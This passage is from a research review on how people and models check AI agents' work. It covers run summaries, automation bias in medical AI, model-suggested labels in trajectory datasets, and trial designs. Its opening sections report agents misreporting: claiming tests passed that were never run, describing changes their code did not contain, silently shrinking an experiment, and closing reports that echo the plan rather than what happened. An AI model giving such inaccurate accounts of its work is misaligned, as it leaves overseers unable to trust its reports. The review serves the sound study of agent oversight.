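Small choices are harder to catch with a search. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. A summary could truthfully report that the agent had run the experiment without mentioning the sample size. It can also omit that the agent failed to find some information. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth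 price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

What a summary emphasises also influences readers' judgments. In an earlier experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a run. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart of sensible steps would give that impression.

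A summary of the museum run could easily give the same impression. "The agent calculated the average, fixed an error in its script and double-checked the result" is true, but it draws the reader's attention to the arithmetic, which was fine, and away from the labels on the bills.

Finally, a summary can repeat the agent's own account of its success. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a report that all tests had passed when the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 code changes by agents, in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a description of work that the change didn't contain.

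An agent's closing report may be least reliable when the run doesn't go as planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the actions in each plan, log and closing report into six types, such as reading files and running commands. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Sorting errors could explain some of this, because a badly sorted log would look unlike both the plan and the report. If the pattern is real, a summariser that relies on the closing report will tend to describe what the agent meant to do.

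Asking another model to check the agent's claims may not solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, judge whether the logs supported claims in the reports. The model was much too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person accepted 36%. They chose the sample to cover the model's different verdicts, so it doesn't show that most claims in such reports are false. Newer models are probably better at this, but anyone who uses one to write summaries should first compare its judgements with a person's.

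Estes and colleagues suggest labelling the agent's explanations separately from what its tools returned. For the museum run, such a summary might contain these two entries:

- **Agent's explanation (step 4):** there are six monthly bills.
- **Tool output (step 3):** six rows, labelled "Jan–Feb", "Mar–Apr" and so on.

Most readers would spot the contradiction even though the summary doesn't point it out, but only if the summariser includes the row labels. A factual summary is therefore less likely to repeat the agent's account, but it can still omit details the reader needs.

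Estes and colleagues plan to test their summaries by showing reviewers the code change alone, with the raw trajectory, or with the extracted evidence. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. Including some runs in which the summary leaves out the decisive step would show how often reviewers look beyond what the summary mentions.

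## What happens when the machine proposes a verdict

A machine proposing a verdict on the museum run might attribute the failure to the misreading at step 4, which a reviewer can check against the row labels in a minute. It might instead attribute the failure to the misspelled column name at step 5, which the agent fixed two steps later. A reviewer who accepts the second verdict despite the fix shows automation bias. Most experiments on automation bias come from medicine, but several teams building trajectory datasets now show annotators a model's verdict before they decide.

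### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it with other studies of doctors using AI. In the experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The researchers made up suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

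The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

By these figures, the least experienced group got about 62% of the 40 later mammograms right. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion, so they added errors of their own and missed most of the machine's.

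The drop may overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the higher figures come from mammograms with correct advice, which may have helped. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those from systems hospitals use. No patient's treatment depended on the answers.

AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But a list of suspicious steps in a trajectory could have the same effect if reviewers read the other steps less carefully.

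*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm et al., 2025) found that experience offered more protection against this bias. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

Without AI, the least experienced readers were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings. With AI, that fell to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up scan rose from 9 to 21. The very experienced readers were certain the spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI. But each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence that AI doesn't sway experts in general.

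With help from the same AI, the beginners raised their detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, although they cleared fewer of the healthy patients. Many hospitals would accept more false alarms in return, because a missed aneurysm can be fatal. Average reading time across all nine readers fell from 179 seconds to 136.

Some readers had reasons other than trust to follow the AI. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A reviewer of agents might similarly accept a machine's verdict because the employer requires a written explanation only for overruling it.

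People seem to defer to human experts in the same way. In another experiment described by Sánchez, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much whether researchers attributed it to a human expert or a machine. Warning people may not be enough to prevent this. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. Since every participant had the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

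### Following good and bad advice

A study of 22 endoscopists shows how often people change a verdict after seeing the machine's. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, used 96 videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged whether each video showed precancerous or cancerous tissue, once with AI and once without. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of verdicts:

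| Verdict without AI | AI's verdict | Pairs | Verdict changed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) |
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 (2%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 (6%) |

The endoscopists changed their verdict in 34% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, but in only 2% when it agreed. A second look at the video is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes.

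They followed correct advice only slightly more often than wrong advice, and the gap could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that they could tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy still rose from 69% to 74%, because the AI was right 85% of the time and had many more chances to correct them than to mislead them. On the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 45% to 36%.

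Roser and colleagues emphasize the advice that people ignored more. In 16% of all cases, the endoscopists were wrong when the AI was right. They would have done better to accept every verdict, but that strategy only helps when the AI is more accurate than the people using it.

Machines that look for the root cause of an agent's failure are much less reliable than this. The best method that Liang and colleagues tested, running on GPT-5.5, identified the exact labelled step in 45% of runs. Newer models may do better. But if reviewers follow good and bad advice about equally often, a machine that is right 45% of the time would make them less accurate whenever they would be right more often than that on their own.

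### When suggestions help

The strongest evidence for machine suggestions comes from large randomised trials. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They did 44% less reading, with no loss in specificity. In a trial of 685 patients having a colonoscopy, doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Both trials counted what doctors found with the AI's help, so these figures already account for any cancers or growths they missed because of wrong suggestions. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer.

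Help with open-ended diagnosis has been less successful. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old, but a stronger one would not necessarily help more, because the physicians with access to better answers made little use of them.

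Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily people can check the advice. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, machines will help most when they point reviewers to something visible in a log, such as a command that deletes a directory. A claim that step 4 caused the failure is harder to check, because the reviewer also has to rule out earlier errors and later repairs.

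Regular use of AI may also worsen people's unaided work. Nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could explain the drop, but a team that uses the same people for assisted and blind labelling should still check whether their blind work gets worse.

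### How shared suggestions inflate agreement

When reviewers see the same suggestion, they can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. Suppose two reviewers judge a set of runs, half of which succeeded. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of runs and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.16.

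Now give both of them verdicts from a machine that is right 60% of the time. Each reviewer adopts the machine's verdict on a random 60% of runs and judges the rest alone. A reviewer's accuracy is now

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64

Their agreement depends on who adopted the machine's verdict:

- On 36% of runs both did, so they always agree.
- On 16% neither did, so they agree 58% of the time, as before.
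- On 48% only one did. They agree when the machine and the other reviewer are both right or both wrong, which is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time.

Total agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.54 = 71%, and kappa rises to 0.42. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement rises from "slight" to "moderate", although each reviewer now makes more mistakes.

A good machine also raises kappa, as the last row below shows for one that is right 90% of the time:

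| Machine's verdicts | One reviewer's accuracy | Kappa | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.16 | 78% |
| 60% accurate | 64% | 0.42 | 65% |
| 90% accurate | 82% | 0.54 | 88% |

Kappa therefore can't show whether the suggestions helped. The weak machine also lowers the accuracy of a three-reviewer majority by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for a single reviewer, because all three reviewers share the machine's errors.

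Scoring the machine against labels from reviewers who saw its verdicts also makes it look more accurate than it is. For one of these reviewers, the machine would match 82% of the labels made after seeing its verdicts, but only 54% of those made unaided.

### Suggested labels in trajectory datasets

Reading long runs without help is slow, so dataset builders have good reason to use machine suggestions. Zhang and colleagues limited theirs to factual summaries. Three other teams showed annotators a model's verdict, and none compared the resulting labels with labels people made without seeing one.

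Liang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose a few places where each failed web search might have gone wrong, with a reason and an error type for each place. An annotator then checked the proposals and could move, relabel or reject them. Each of the 1,243 runs had a single annotator, one of four members of the research team, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have chosen the same step. If an annotator accepted a plausible but wrong proposal, nobody could tell from the data.

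The model also had the correct answer to each question, which the guidelines barred annotators from using to justify their labels. The answer could still have influenced those labels through the model's proposals. For example, the model could flag a search as the mistake based on which page held the answer, even though the search looked reasonable at the time.

To reduce the risk of circular scoring, Liang and colleagues generated the proposals with a model that was not among the three they later tested. But one of those three, Claude Opus 4.8, is a newer model in the same family as the proposing model and may tend to pick the same steps. It scored well below GPT-5.5, so there is no sign of a large advantage.

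The model that graded proposed repairs was validated more carefully. An independent person judged 872 grading criteria without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model with a kappa of 0.71. Having someone label a sample of runs without seeing the proposed labels would have shown how much the proposals influenced the error labels.

In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence for each failed coding run, and two people reviewed them separately. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 and was 0.83 for the type of cause. Weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for when the decisive error occurred, when the run became unrecoverable and when the failure first became visible.

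Those figures are surprisingly high for such difficult judgements. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses and the runs were fairly short, which may explain part of the agreement, but the shared draft may explain more. A kappa of 0.94 could mean that the draft was excellent, that the annotators seldom questioned it, or some of both.

Qi and colleagues showed the annotators of each run the answers of three models, each of which had also seen details of why the run failed. To check for anchoring, they published how often each model's answer matched the final label:

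| Model | Customer-service runs | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

Qi and colleagues correctly conclude that no single model consistently determined the labels, but annotators could still have copied from different models on different runs. In the coding runs, the three match rates add up to 136%, so every final label could have come from one of the models, with some from GPT-5.4, some from Claude, and the rest naming a step that more than one model had chosen.

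High match rates don't prove anchoring either. A capable model that has seen the failing test should often find the right step, and a careful person would often find it without seeing the model's answer. Even a 77% match rate could come entirely from people and models being right about the same runs. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how often annotators would have chosen the model's step if they hadn't seen its answer.

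Anchoring could also have favoured these three models in the benchmark, because Qi and colleagues later tested them on the same runs. The published scores show little sign of this. On customer service, the three models averaged 46%, compared with 45% for four models whose answers the annotators hadn't seen. On coding, the averages were 15% and 13%. This comparison is crude, because the models no longer had the failure details when they were tested and may have given different answers from those the annotators saw.

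### Trials in text annotation and agent review

In the clearest recent trial, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label the themes in short quotes from community conversations about topics such as vaccination. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Each worker took part in only one condition, and five people labelled each quote.

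On the main set of quotes, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested were chosen by a majority of unaided workers. When workers could see the suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the suggested labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

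The suggestions also changed the labels enough that a researcher would draw quite different conclusions from them. Unaided workers found 4 quotes in which people said data had guided their decision about vaccination, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

GPT-4 appeared much more accurate when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided ones. The suggestions saved the workers no time, although they felt more confident. They also had to rate the suggestions, which accounts for some of the extra time they took.

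The trial can't establish whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes are a matter of interpretation. The suggestions may have included things that hurried workers had missed. But the trial does show that labels made with a model's help are a poor test of that model.

The nearest equivalent for agents comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). At least two annotators graded each of 106 runs of a web-browsing agent. They first recorded their own verdicts, then saw an AI judge's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

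After seeing the AI judge's output, the annotators reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63, while their agreement with each other fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53.

That fall in kappa is another case of the kappa paradox. The annotators disagreed on 22 runs before seeing the judge's verdict and on 18 afterwards, so their raw agreement rose from 79% to 83%. But the published figures imply that they passed about 40% of the runs at first and about a quarter later. With fewer passes, the agreement expected by chance rose more than raw agreement.

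At least some of the changes were probably improvements. One annotator had accepted a run because the agent, looking for a weekly house cleaner, had set a "weekly" filter. After reading the AI judge's comments, the annotator noticed that the recommended cleaner came from a different source, which didn't confirm weekly visits. The researchers also had an expert reread 30 runs that the annotators of Lù and colleagues had passed, and the expert rejected 8 of them. People seem to overlook failures, though the expert was applying different rules.

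No group took a second look without the AI's verdict, so we don't know how many annotators would have changed their minds anyway. The researchers also didn't plant wrong verdicts to measure how many annotators would accept them.

The experiment exposes a problem with how the researchers assess their judge. They conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but their figure for its agreement with people, 0.58, appears to come from labels that people gave after seeing the judge's verdict. On the blind labels, people agreed with each other considerably better (0.57) than with the judge (0.39).

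In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a language model and human reviewers separately checked 225 runs of industrial maintenance agents for claims or actions that the evidence didn't support. Kappa between them was 0.456, close to the blind figure for the web-browsing runs. The model flagged 79% of the runs and the reviewers 68%. They disagreed on roughly 50 runs, and in most of those only the model had flagged a problem. These disagreements identify the runs most worth a closer look, and many might have disappeared if the reviewers had seen the model's labels first.

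### How to measure the effect

The easiest way to test whether suggestions influence annotators is to have the model produce one for every run but hide a random tenth of them until the annotator has finished labeling the run. If annotators choose the model's step in 70% of runs when they can see it and 50% when they can't, the suggestions are changing labels. A dataset the size of Liang and colleagues' would have about 124 blind runs, enough to detect a gap of that size. The test doesn't measure whether the changes make the labels more accurate.

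To learn how a machine's proposed verdict affects reviewers, researchers need runs with a known answer and some wrong suggestions. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, got their wrong suggestions from a real but weak AI system, which was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Qualified and student radiographers gave a diagnosis before seeing any AI output. They then saw a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the AI and, finally, its diagnosis. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at images that showed an injury or disease.

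Testing reviewers with an AI's real errors is more realistic than testing them with invented ones, but real errors tend to occur on cases that people also find hard. In the Barrett's study, unaided endoscopists were right 73% of the time on cases the AI got right and 45% of the time on those it got wrong. A researcher who looked only at assisted verdicts could mistake this difference in difficulty for automation bias. Planting wrong suggestions on randomly chosen runs avoids the problem. For the museum run, some reviewers would see no suggestion, some would see step 4 suggested, and others would see the misspelling at step 5 suggested.

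Recording reviewers' first judgements lets researchers count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Both counts matter because a net gain of 5 points in accuracy could come from 5 corrections per 100 runs, or from 25 corrections and 20 new mistakes. The machine in the second case would be much more dangerous if its accuracy later dropped.

People who record their own judgement before seeing a suggestion may also be less swayed by it, since they have already worked out an answer and may want to defend it. Studies with this design could therefore underestimate the suggestion's influence when it comes first, as it did for all three trajectory datasets. Random assignment can settle this too, with some reviewers recording a verdict before they see the suggestion and the others seeing it from the start.

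The trial on trajectories would be feasible. If reviewers find the planted root cause 70% of the time unaided and 55% of the time with a wrong suggestion, detecting that difference reliably takes about 160 reviews in each group, or roughly 190 hours in total at 35 minutes per review. The trial would need more reviews if each person reviewed many runs, because one reviewer's verdicts tend to resemble each other. A third group with correct suggestions would add about 95 hours and show how much those suggestions improve accuracy.
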